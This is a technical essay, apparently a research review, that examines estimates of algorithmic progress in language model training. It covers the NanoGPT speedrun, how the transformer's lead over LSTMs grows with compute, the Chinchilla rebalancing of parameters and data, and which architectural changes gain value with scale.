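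Gundlach asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assign each record to one category and found that architecture contributed the most. This category includes changes such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, but nothing as large as the move from LSTMs to transformers. METR also classified the records with Claude's help and found that early records came mostly from changes to the architecture, middle ones from work on attention and on running the chips in parallel, and recent ones more from changes to the optimizer and low-level code.

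The speedrun became 31 times faster in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year, largely because contributors could apply discoveries that others had already made. In METR's classification by origin, techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the speedrun gave 1.6-fold. Progress has since become expensive. METR (2026) later estimated that each further 1 per cent gain costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

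Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, to 2026, which gives his estimate of 1.6-fold a year.

### Fewer operations or faster ones

Training time can fall without a drop in training compute, because software can make the same operations run faster. Gundlach had AI systems estimate the FLOP behind each record and concluded that almost all the time saved came from using fewer operations. Other improvements made training only about 1.1 times faster over the whole competition.

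*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post by one of the record holders, estimates the seconds saved by ten changes to the model or its training and six pieces of engineering during one stretch of 2025. The estimates add up to about 19 seconds for the model and training changes and about 9 for the engineering, from a starting time of around 3 minutes. Engineering's share of the saving, about a third, is larger than Gundlach's overall split would suggest, but 9 seconds is only about 5 per cent of the running time.

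The figure of 1.1 is low partly because Karpathy's starting code was already well optimized. To estimate the earlier gains, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 that Karpathy spent reproducing it in 2024. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 10 and fewer operations a factor of about 3. That leaves a factor of a little over 2, which would come from faster software, although Gundlach warns that the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

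According to METR, Whitfill estimated a 707-fold speed-up since 2019 on fixed hardware, including gains from lower-precision arithmetic and faster attention code, while Gundlach estimated about a 75-fold improvement in cost. Both have FLOP efficiency improving by 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to roughly 30- to 40-fold over seven years, so most of the disagreement must be about other gains. It probably arises because Whitfill measures speed on fixed hardware and Gundlach measures cost. Old code can run very badly on a new chip, so holding the hardware fixed makes later software look better. Byrnes thinks such optimizations could give a 20-fold gain over a crude early implementation, but that the gains are limited because a chip cannot be more than fully used.

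### How the two records compare

Between 2019 and 2023, the period that both cover, Gundlach's ablation experiments predict a gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77-fold. The two look closer over a longer period. From 2012 to 2023, the experiments imply a 155-fold gain for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP, or 1.58-fold a year, which is close to the speedrun's 1.61. However, the 155-fold gain includes the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better split between parameters and tokens, and the speedrun includes neither.

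Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks do not work in larger models and that contributors have over-fitted their methods to the benchmark, but he also thinks his team probably missed some innovations. The ratio of the two figures, about 2.4, roughly indicates how much they could have missed in four years. At the same pace, the missing gains over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 would be about 11-fold, which would still leave a gap of more than 25-fold.

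Some of the tricks are specific to the benchmark. The record holder's post describes a model with fewer than 100 special scalars that control its connections, and it trained noticeably faster with 56 or 72 of them than with 64. The best guess is that this was due to how the chips read memory. But Muon first appeared in the speedrun, and developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2.

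The speedrun's gains also show no sign of growing with scale. Gundlach found that the recipe produced similar improvements in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the usual size, though they were slightly smaller than in the usual model. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale.

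## Does the transformer's lead over the LSTM grow with compute?

Scale can explain the gap left by the ablation experiments only if some change, most likely the move from LSTMs to transformers, helped more in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained both architectures at a range of sizes. The transformer's lead grew from about 8-fold at a loss of 5.3 to about 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, and an earlier experiment on speech suggests the same trend. How fast the lead grows is much less certain, because the estimate depends on how well a small, single-layer LSTM represents LSTMs in general.

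### Two families of small models

The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, with one layer for every 16 units of width, up to 16 layers at 256 units. The LSTMs had between 1.6 and 20.5 million parameters and were up to 384 units wide, but all had a single layer. Every model was trained on 128-token passages from C4, the same web text as in the ablations, with 40 training tokens per parameter, twice the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The extra tokens ensured that no run stopped before its most efficient point.

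Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. At each of 11 widths, they tried eight learning rates in short runs that used 5 per cent of the full token budget, then fitted a parabola to the results to find the best one. They fitted a power law to these best rates and used it to set the learning rate for every model in the main experiment.

To get a scaling curve, they plotted each model's loss throughout training against the compute it had used so far. They kept only the points where no other model of the same family had a lower loss for the same compute. Then they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the points from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

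transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

When the irreducible loss was left as a free parameter, its fitted value was close to 1.9 for both architectures. The choice of value matters little here because these small models' losses are far above it.

The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, so its older components made little difference to the slope.

### The gain at two levels of loss

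The fits give the compute each architecture needs to reach a given loss. At a loss of 5.3, the excess is 3.4, so the transformer needs (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093), or about 1.25 × 10^15 FLOP, and the LSTM needs (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067), or about 8.5 × 10^15. The same calculation for a loss of 4.4 gives the second row of this table.

| Loss | Transformer needs (FLOP) | LSTM needs (FLOP) | Gain from the published fits | Gain reported |
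|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.25 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25 | 29 |

Rounding alone can explain why the last two columns differ. With an exponent of 0.0665 instead of 0.067, the LSTM would need about a third more compute to reach a loss of 4.4.

By the formula for the gain, the transformer's lead is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in that compute therefore multiplies the lead by about 2.4.

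Gundlach and colleagues also report a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. They estimate that a notable 2023 model used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, which implies about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP in 2017. Their published fits give a gain of about 130 if the transformer is trained with that much compute and about 34 if the LSTM is. The reported 77 falls between the two, so it is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but its second digit is unreliable.

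### How much of this did the experiment observe?

The runs cover a narrow range of compute. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, the largest LSTM, which had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, used about 10^17 FLOP. The fit starts at 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM's exponent is estimated from only one order of magnitude of compute. The largest transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP.

Of the four compute figures in the table, only the transformer's 3.4 × 10^16 lies inside the range used for the fits. The LSTM's 8.5 × 10^15 falls just below it. The 29-fold gain depends on an LSTM with about eight times the compute of any that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, where LSTM runs support the fit, the transformer's lead roughly doubles, from about 7-fold to about 14-fold. The larger gains are extrapolated from that trend.

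The statistical errors look much smaller than this. Gundlach and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of ±0.001 for the LSTM's exponent, but many of the points on the curve come from the same few training runs, so they are not independent. The interval mostly reflects how closely the points follow a straight line. Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the irreducible loss and the choice of data to matter more than errors in the fit.

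Anson Ho made a similar criticism of an earlier version of the paper in his review for Epoch AI. He found its case for scale-dependence fairly persuasive, but he did not want to rely too heavily on one study that extrapolates its results by about five orders of magnitude. He also pointed out that the dependence on scale might change with scale. These runs cannot show whether the two lines bend at larger budgets.

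The estimates have also changed between versions. The gains were 6.3-fold and 26-fold in the earlier version that Ho discussed, and are 7.9-fold and 29-fold in the current one. The estimate for all algorithmic progress up to 2023 changed much more, falling from 6,930-fold in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published with the ICML conference to 3,360-fold in the later text.

A university group should be able to afford a better test, which would train LSTMs at 10^18 FLOP to check the 29-fold gain directly. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

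### Was the LSTM good enough?

If the LSTM was poorly trained, the transformer's measured lead is too large. If the LSTM was trained worse at larger sizes, the measured growth of that lead is also too large. A well-chosen baseline therefore matters more here than in a comparison at one scale.

There is some support for using a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a smaller exponent. They cite *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), a study of speech models at Amazon, which found that LSTMs did best with one layer for every 256 units of width. This rule suggests one or two layers at the widths Gundlach and colleagues tested but more at larger widths, whereas the extrapolated line describes an LSTM with a single layer at every size.

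The poor result with two layers is also a little suspicious. A model 384 units wide needs 50,257 × 384, or 19.3 million, parameters for its table of tokens, while the LSTM layer has only about 1.2 million. Most of the operations therefore go into scoring every possible next token. A second layer would add only about 6 per cent more operations, so even a small improvement would justify it. The second layer made results worse, which suggests that the deeper LSTMs were hard to train. Droppo and Elibol gave their LSTMs layer normalization and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Both make deep networks easier to train. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM without these aids because they wanted a design that would have been available in 2012.

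By the same arithmetic, the two families use extra compute differently. The token table holds 12.9 million of the widest transformer's 29 million parameters, so more than half of the parameters relate tokens to each other. In the widest LSTM, about 6 per cent do. This could explain some of the difference in slope, which might shrink in models large enough for the table to be a small part of the total.

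A short training signal also handicapped the LSTM. The passages were 128 tokens long, but the LSTM's signal went back through only 32 of them, a setting that Gundlach and colleagues took from a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs. The LSTM therefore got no direct training to remember anything for longer than 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from all 128. A longer window would need more memory but hardly any more operations, so it would add little to the LSTM's FLOP count. It is unclear whether it would have helped, since long training signals can be unstable in recurrent networks.

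Dropout, on the other hand, cannot explain the gap, because the LSTM did better without it.

Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent. Other researchers who used the same tokenizer and similar data got transformer exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, which gives some support to the paper's transformer estimate, but its LSTM estimate has no comparable check.

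Poor tuning can also flatten a scaling curve. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained recurrent language models on increasingly large samples of text, and the larger models began to fall behind the trend. Raising the batch sizes and learning rates usually removed much of the shortfall. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted the learning rate with model size, but they kept the batch size and the other optimizer settings fixed.

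### Earlier experiments on the exponent

Before 2025, most of the evidence suggested that architecture does not change the slope. Hestness and colleagues compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which apply several layers of processing between one word and the next. As training text increased, both improved with almost exactly the same exponent, 0.0656. LSTMs with four layers did about 1.5 per cent worse than those with two, but they improved at the same rate. In speech recognition, an LSTM system and one that added attention to LSTM layers also shared an exponent, of about 0.30. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures shift the curve without making it steeper.

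None of their models was a transformer, though. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) came closer to comparing the transformer with the LSTM. It trained three kinds of neural machine translation (NMT) model, each with about 300 million parameters, on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One was a standard transformer, which reads the source sentence with one stack of layers and writes the translation with another. The second replaced the writing stack with an LSTM, and the third was a single-stack transformer like the GPT models. The same data-scaling exponent fitted all three well, so the LSTM hybrid could match the transformer at any target loss with a fixed multiple of the data.

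That seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, but the hybrid still used a transformer to process the source sentence. Bansal and colleagues also warn that their finding may not hold for very different kinds of architecture.

More importantly, both studies measured how loss falls with data, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured how it falls with compute. The compute exponent, αβ/(α+β), depends on the parameter exponent, α, as well as the data exponent, β. Suppose two architectures both have the data exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found, 0.28, but one has a parameter exponent of 0.34 and the other 0.20. Their compute exponents are 0.154 and 0.117, but an experiment that varies only the data would find the same exponent for both.

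The results of Hestness and colleagues include a small example of this. Their two-layer and four-layer LSTMs have the same data exponent, but the best model size grew as the amount of text to the power 0.69 for two layers and 0.78 for four. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, their compute exponents are about 0.039 and 0.037. So the older evidence shows that many changes leave the data exponent unchanged, but it is weak evidence against a difference in compute exponents.

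Droppo and Elibol did measure compute, and they compared pure LSTMs with pure transformers. They trained both on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands and queries to predict the next stretch of sound. The exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, and the irreducible loss was the same for both. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to overtake it as models grew.

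The speech result agrees with Gundlach and colleagues that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but the growth is slower, as compute to the power 0.18 rather than 0.39. If compute rose a million-fold, the advantage would grow 12-fold by the speech exponents and about 210-fold by the language exponents. The two tasks are very different, and the speech models minimized the absolute error in a sound signal, not the error in predicting a token. But the speech LSTMs also had the extra layers, normalization and residual connections that the language LSTMs lacked, so a better baseline may partly explain why the transformer's advantage grew more slowly in speech.

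### Why attention might scale better

Nobody has established why the transformer's loss should fall faster with compute. The most common conjecture is that the LSTM is limited by having to compress everything it has read into a state of fixed size. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, the widest LSTM's state is two vectors of 384 numbers each. The widest transformer can look back at a vector of 256 numbers for each of 128 tokens in each of 16 layers, or about half a million numbers.

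An LSTM needs more units to have a larger memory. Droppo and Elibol count 4u(2u + 1) parameters in an LSTM layer with u units, so doubling the memory takes about four times as many parameters. A transformer's memory grows with the length of the text, without extra parameters.

On this account, a small model mostly learns patterns between neighbouring words, which an LSTM handles well. As models grow, more of the remaining error would depend on distant text, and the LSTM would fall further behind. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fell behind only on later tokens, which is consistent with this account. They also found that loss fell faster with position in the passage in larger models, which suggests that larger models make better use of earlier text. But they compared the architectures at equal numbers of parameters, not equal compute, so their result supports this account but does not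 measure the gain.

The conjecture is hard to apply to the experiment of Gundlach and colleagues, because a passage of 128 tokens has little distant text. If the transformer's advantage comes from memory, the advantage should grow faster with longer passages, and the measured exponents would understate it. Ho and colleagues also expect that tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context could favour the transformer more. If the advantage did not change with passage length, it would have to come from something else, perhaps depth or how easily the networks train. An experiment that varied passage length could distinguish between these explanations.

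A transformer also needs more compute per token on longer passages, while an LSTM needs the same amount at any length. Droppo and Elibol calculate that comparing each token with all the earlier ones becomes the largest part of a transformer layer's work once the context is more than six times the layer's width, or about 1,500 tokens for a width of 256. A longer memory therefore saves fewer FLOP than the improvement in loss might suggest, at least for narrow models.

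### Why the historical data give only sevenfold

Ho and colleagues attributed a 7.2-fold gain to the transformer, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This seems far below 77-fold, but their method could not have found a gain that grows much with scale, because they fitted one equation to 103 transformers and 127 other models and assumed that the transformer lowers loss by the same proportion in every case. The best estimate of that reduction was 4.6 per cent.

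Cutting loss by a fixed percentage is equivalent to multiplying compute by a nearly fixed factor. In their main fit, the exponents for parameters and data combine to about 0.025 for compute, so a loss ratio of 0.954 gives a gain of (1/0.954)^(1/0.025), or about 6.5-fold. They calculate a gain of 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10^25. With the exponents of Gundlach and colleagues, the gain would grow about 15-fold over the same thousandfold increase in compute.

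The estimate is therefore an average over models of many sizes. It also depends heavily on the very small exponent: with an exponent of 0.067, a 4.6 per cent cut would imply only a 2-fold gain. Neither the estimate of 7.2 nor its interval is good evidence about whether the gain grows with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues compare their 77-fold gain with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues do mention a 61-fold gain, but as an example from Hernandez and Brown, who calculated it for English-to-French translation. The two similar figures are therefore for different tasks, language modelling and translation. Ho and colleagues' own estimate for language models is about ten times lower.

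Hernandez and Brown started from Seq2Seq, an LSTM translation system from 2014 that took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The full training run of the smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the model reached the same quality as Seq2Seq about 20 per cent of the way through. It therefore needed about 61 times less compute to match Seq2Seq (4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18)).

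They repeated the calculation for GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, which also used LSTMs but added attention between the two languages. Training GNMT took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The larger transformer matched it after 68 per cent of a run of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, a gain of only 9-fold. GNMT was the harder target and used more compute, so if the LSTM design had stayed the same and the gain grew with scale, the gain should have been more than 61-fold. Instead it was about a seventh of that, apparently because two years of work had made recurrent systems much better. The 61-fold figure includes that work as well as the move to the transformer.

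## Why does rebalancing parameters and data save more at larger budgets?

Rebalancing parameters and training text saves more at larger budgets because the error in the older rule for splitting the budget grows with compute. It is one of two changes that Gundlach and colleagues count as scale-dependent. The other is the transformer, which seems to have made loss fall faster with compute. They estimate that rebalancing gives a 3.7-fold saving at the scale of a notable 2023 model, but other reasonable assumptions reduce this to about 1.5-fold, and the largest models of the time did not follow the old rule closely.

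### One budget, two penalties

Since training compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, adding 1 per cent more parameters at the cost of 1 per cent of the tokens lowers the parameter penalty, P/N^α, by about α per cent and raises the data penalty, Q/D^β, by about β per cent. At the best split, the two effects cancel:

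α·P/N^α = β·Q/D^β

With the published exponents, the best balance of parameters and data leaves the parameter penalty at about 45 per cent of the excess loss and the data penalty at about 55 per cent, whatever the budget. A rule that shrinks one penalty faster than the other must eventually move away from this split as the budget grows.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute should therefore go with about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated these exponents in three ways. They got a parameter exponent of 0.50 by finding the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute along their training curves, 0.49 by training models of many sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and 0.46 by fitting their loss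 formula. By these estimates, ten times the compute should go with roughly three times the parameters and three times the text.

They tested the new rule at 10^21 FLOP, where a model with 2.80 billion parameters beat one with 4.74 billion, the size they took from the old rule. They also trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent.

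Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher does not isolate the effect of rebalancing, because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. Together, these two changes improved a smaller test model. The test at 10^21 FLOP avoids this problem, but its two models differ in size by a factor of only 1.7.

### Deriving the gain

To turn the correction into a compute-equivalent gain, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is true and that developers had been following the rule of Kaplan and colleagues. After converting units, they write that rule as

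N = 3.6 × 10^−6 · C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

Putting these values into the loss formula gives the loss L that such a run reaches. A balanced run needs 5.4 × 10^19/(L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP to reach the same loss, and dividing C by this amount gives the gain:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 · C · (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

The first term in the brackets is the parameter penalty and the second is the data penalty. C is the old method's budget.

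With a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the old rule trains 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. The parameter penalty of 0.093 and the data penalty of 0.433 bring the loss to about 2.22. A balanced run reaches the same loss with about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP by training 3.2 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. The gain is the ratio of the two budgets, about 3.7.

| Budget (FLOP) | Old rule: parameters, tokens | Balanced: parameters, tokens | Gain |
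|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 50 million, 3.3 billion | 81 million, 2.1 billion | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 640 million, 26 billion | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4.0 trillion | 18 |

The two rules recommend the same split at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so rebalancing saves nothing there. Near that point, even a sizeable error in the split wastes little compute, because loss changes slowly around the best split. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

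Under the old rule, the data penalty from training on too little text dominates at larger budgets, making up about 91 per cent of the excess loss at 10^24 FLOP. Since tokens grow only as C^0.27, this penalty falls by about 16 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, while the excess loss of a balanced run falls by about 30 per cent.

Gundlach and colleagues describe the gain as scale-dependent but not a simple change of exponent. At very large budgets, however, it approaches a simple change of exponent, because the data penalty makes up nearly all of the unbalanced run's reducible loss. That penalty falls as C^(−0.0756), compared with C^(−0.154) for the balanced run's reducible loss. By the formula for two power laws, the gain then grows as C^0.51.

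They offer this limit as an approximation for budgets of roughly 10^23 FLOP and above:

M(C) ≈ 6.13 × 10^−12 · C^0.508

The approximation is too low at 10^23 FLOP, where it gives 3.0 and the full formula gives 7.3. It drops the parameter penalty, which is still 13 per cent of the excess loss at that scale, and raising the excess loss to the power 6.5 magnifies the omission. The two formulas do not agree to within 10 per cent until about 10^29 FLOP.

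### Why the older exponents were wrong

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the older rule's error to experiments on small models, a parameter count that left out the token embeddings, and a warm-up of fixed length. They cite two 2024 papers, one of them by Pearce and Song.

Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, and many had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones.

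The way parameters are counted also matters for small models. Kaplan and colleagues left out the token embedding table because this gave cleaner trends. Their models ranged from two layers of width 128, with about 0.4 million parameters outside the table, to 48 layers of width 1,600, with about 1.5 billion. The table adds about 6.4 million parameters to the smallest model and 80 million to the largest. The parameter count therefore grows about 3,750-fold across this range without the table, but only about 230-fold with it. Leaving the table out makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

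The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every run. At 10^18 FLOP, where their rule calls for about 3.3 billion tokens, the warm-up would take up almost half of the training. The long warm-up made short runs perform worse, so small budgets seemed to need more tokens than they did. This effect disappears at large budgets. As a result, the estimated best number of tokens starts too high and grows too slowly with budget, and the estimated best number of parameters grows too fast.

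Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the later part of the schedule. Kaplan and colleagues lowered the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens in every run and used the intermediate losses as estimates for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the estimates made short runs look worse than they would have been with a proper schedule. This error would push the exponents in the same direction as the fixed warm-up.

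*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, reproduces Kaplan and colleagues' result by copying their batch size, their learning-rate schedule and, for this test only, their parameter count, which leaves out the network's last layer. The resulting exponent is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute at their fixed batch size. Their better-known figure of 0.73 comes from a correction for batch size.

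Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their rule could not hold indefinitely. The amount of text it calls for grows so slowly that, at some budget, their compute law would predict a lower loss than their data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at very roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of about ten, and suggested that this point might mark the best performance transformers could reach. With hindsight, a simpler interpretation is that the rule gave large models too little text.

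### How firm is the 3.7?

There is some doubt about how to read the old rule, which Kaplan and colleagues stated in terms of the minimum compute. A run approaches that minimum only with very small batches. At the critical batch size, which they considered a good compromise between speed and efficiency, it uses twice the minimum. For an actual budget of 10^21 FLOP, the rule therefore gives 4.7 billion parameters, the size that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. Gundlach and colleagues' version gives 7.7 billion because it treats the budget as the minimum compute. The whole difference comes from the factor of two, raised to the power 0.73.

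The constants in the loss formula are also in dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Erdil, Besiroglu and others, found that the published constants do not fit data extracted from the original paper. Its new fit agreed with the other two methods of Hoffmann and colleagues. At Gopher's budget, the published constants imply about 90 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods imply between 22 and 25 and Chinchilla used 20.

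The general advice to scale parameters and text together has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust, and the replication team lists other groups that reached the same conclusion. One of these groups found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text.

If both exponents in the loss formula are 0.35, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is the same at every budget, and it equals 20 when Q is about 2.85 times P. This version can be used in place of a corrected formula. The table shows the gain with each change alone and with both together.

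| Budget (FLOP) | As Gundlach and colleagues calculate it | Old rule read at the critical batch size | 20 tokens per parameter as the best split | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

The gain grows with the budget in every column from 10^20 FLOP upwards, but its size at 10^24 FLOP varies more than fourfold between columns. We can therefore be much more confident that the gain from rebalancing depends on scale than in any particular multiplier.

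All four columns also assume that the two penalties simply add. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models of at most 16 billion parameters, while the old rule at 10^24 FLOP calls for 1.2 trillion parameters and very little text. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines the penalties differently. In the tests that extrapolated furthest, when both formulas used one restricted selection of runs, its error was 1.57, compared with 9.82 for the Hoffmann formula. With a fuller selection, the errors were almost equal, at 2.32 and 2.46. The additive formula may therefore be least reliable for very lopsided models, where the estimated gains are largest.

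Ho and colleagues earlier made a similar estimate and got a smaller range, from 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 to 4-fold at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. Using a loss function for each of the two scaling laws, they found the lowest loss the older law allowed at each budget and calculated how much compute the newer law needed to match it. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives about 26-fold for PaLM's budget of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

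### Did developers follow the old rule?

Much of this difference disappears if the calculation uses the models developers actually trained. Hoffmann and colleagues list the parameter and token counts of several large models, and Ho and colleagues give PaLM's ratio of tokens to parameters. The table shows the gains calculated from these numbers with the published loss formula, alongside the gains if each developer had followed the old rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it.

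| Model | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Gain from the actual split | Gain if it had followed the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 3.0 | 11 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 3.9 | 13 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 6.3 | 17 |
| PaLM | 540 | 780 | 3.6 | 26 |

All four models were too large for their budgets, but the old rule would have made them much larger. For GPT-3's budget, that rule gives about 510 billion parameters, or about 310 billion when evaluated at the critical batch size. PaLM's 3.6-fold gain is close to the 4-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues.

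Ho and colleagues note that GPT-3 and PaLM used about 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, and take this as a sign that developers were following something close to the old rule. The match is loose. The rule's ratio falls as budgets grow, to about 0.2 at GPT-3's budget, or a little over 0.5 with the batch-size correction. Developers may have taken a general preference for large models from Kaplan and colleagues without applying the exponents. They may also have been limited by the text they had prepared, since three of the four used about 300 billion tokens.

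Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation is not causal evidence and that it is unclear which recipe many developers used. Since actual runs lay between the two rules, developers probably saved less by switching than the closed form implies. If 20 tokens per parameter is the best split, the actual gains would be lower still, about 1.7 to 3.0 for the four models.

### Training past the best split

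The compute-optimal allocation minimizes the cost of training, but developers also pay to run the model, and that cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A smaller model trained on more text can therefore be cheaper overall. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that models smaller than the compute-optimal size are useful when running costs matter.

In the calculation where both exponents are 0.35, a model with half the compute-optimal number of parameters reaches the same loss with about 25 per cent more training compute. It trains on 2.5 times as much text, or 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, and takes about half as much compute to run. The smaller model therefore saves compute overall once running the compute-optimal model would have used more than half as much compute as training it.

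To match the loss of a balanced model, a model a quarter of the best size needs about four times the training compute and 16 times the text. Below about a seventh of the best size, no amount of text is enough, because the excess loss from having too few parameters is already greater than the balanced model's total excess loss.

Measures of algorithmic progress that count only training compute can mislead when developers train a model on more data than the best split calls for. A developer who halves a model's size and uses 25 per cent more compute to train it appears less efficient, although the model is cheaper to use. Chinchilla's measured gain in training compute also leaves out the advantage of being a quarter of Gopher's size.

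## Which other changes keep, gain or lose their value with scale?

Most smaller improvements to the transformer seem to be worth about the same at every scale, at least over the narrow range researchers have tested. Mixture-of-experts models probably become more valuable as compute grows, but estimates of their gain differ by a factor of ten. No clean measurement exists for reinforcement learning. A few other changes, such as better normalization, matter in large runs for reasons that FLOP counts don't reflect.

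### Sorting changes by how much compute they need

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call a change compute-independent if it improves on its predecessor by a similar factor at low and higher levels of compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at the low level but helps a lot at the higher one. They estimated the gains from seven well-known changes using figures in the original papers, then tested five of them in small models.

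| Change | Class | Gain estimated from earlier papers | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
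| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The estimates from earlier papers are rough. The 1.7 for rotary encoding comes from a 65-million-parameter model that did about as well as the 110-million-parameter BERT after the same number of training steps. The 1.67 for layer normalization comes from an LSTM that needed 60 per cent of the usual steps. The upper figure for the transformer compares it with an ensemble of convolutional translation models. The upper figure for mixture-of-experts compares the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways.

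The figure of 4.8 for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, looks like a mistake. Sanderson and colleagues get it by multiplying a twofold difference in model size by a 2.4-fold difference in time per step. But a larger model already takes longer per step, so this seems to count size twice. The time difference alone would give 2.4.

Each of these estimates was made at a single scale, so the labels rest on arguments about where each change is most useful. For two of the four changes labelled dependent, the argument has little to do with training compute. Sparse attention saves the most computation on very long texts, and a developer can lengthen the text without increasing the training compute budget. Multi-query attention makes the parallel "heads" of an attention layer share one set of keys and values, the vectors that a token is matched against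 and reads from. In the original paper, this cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds but left training speed almost unchanged.

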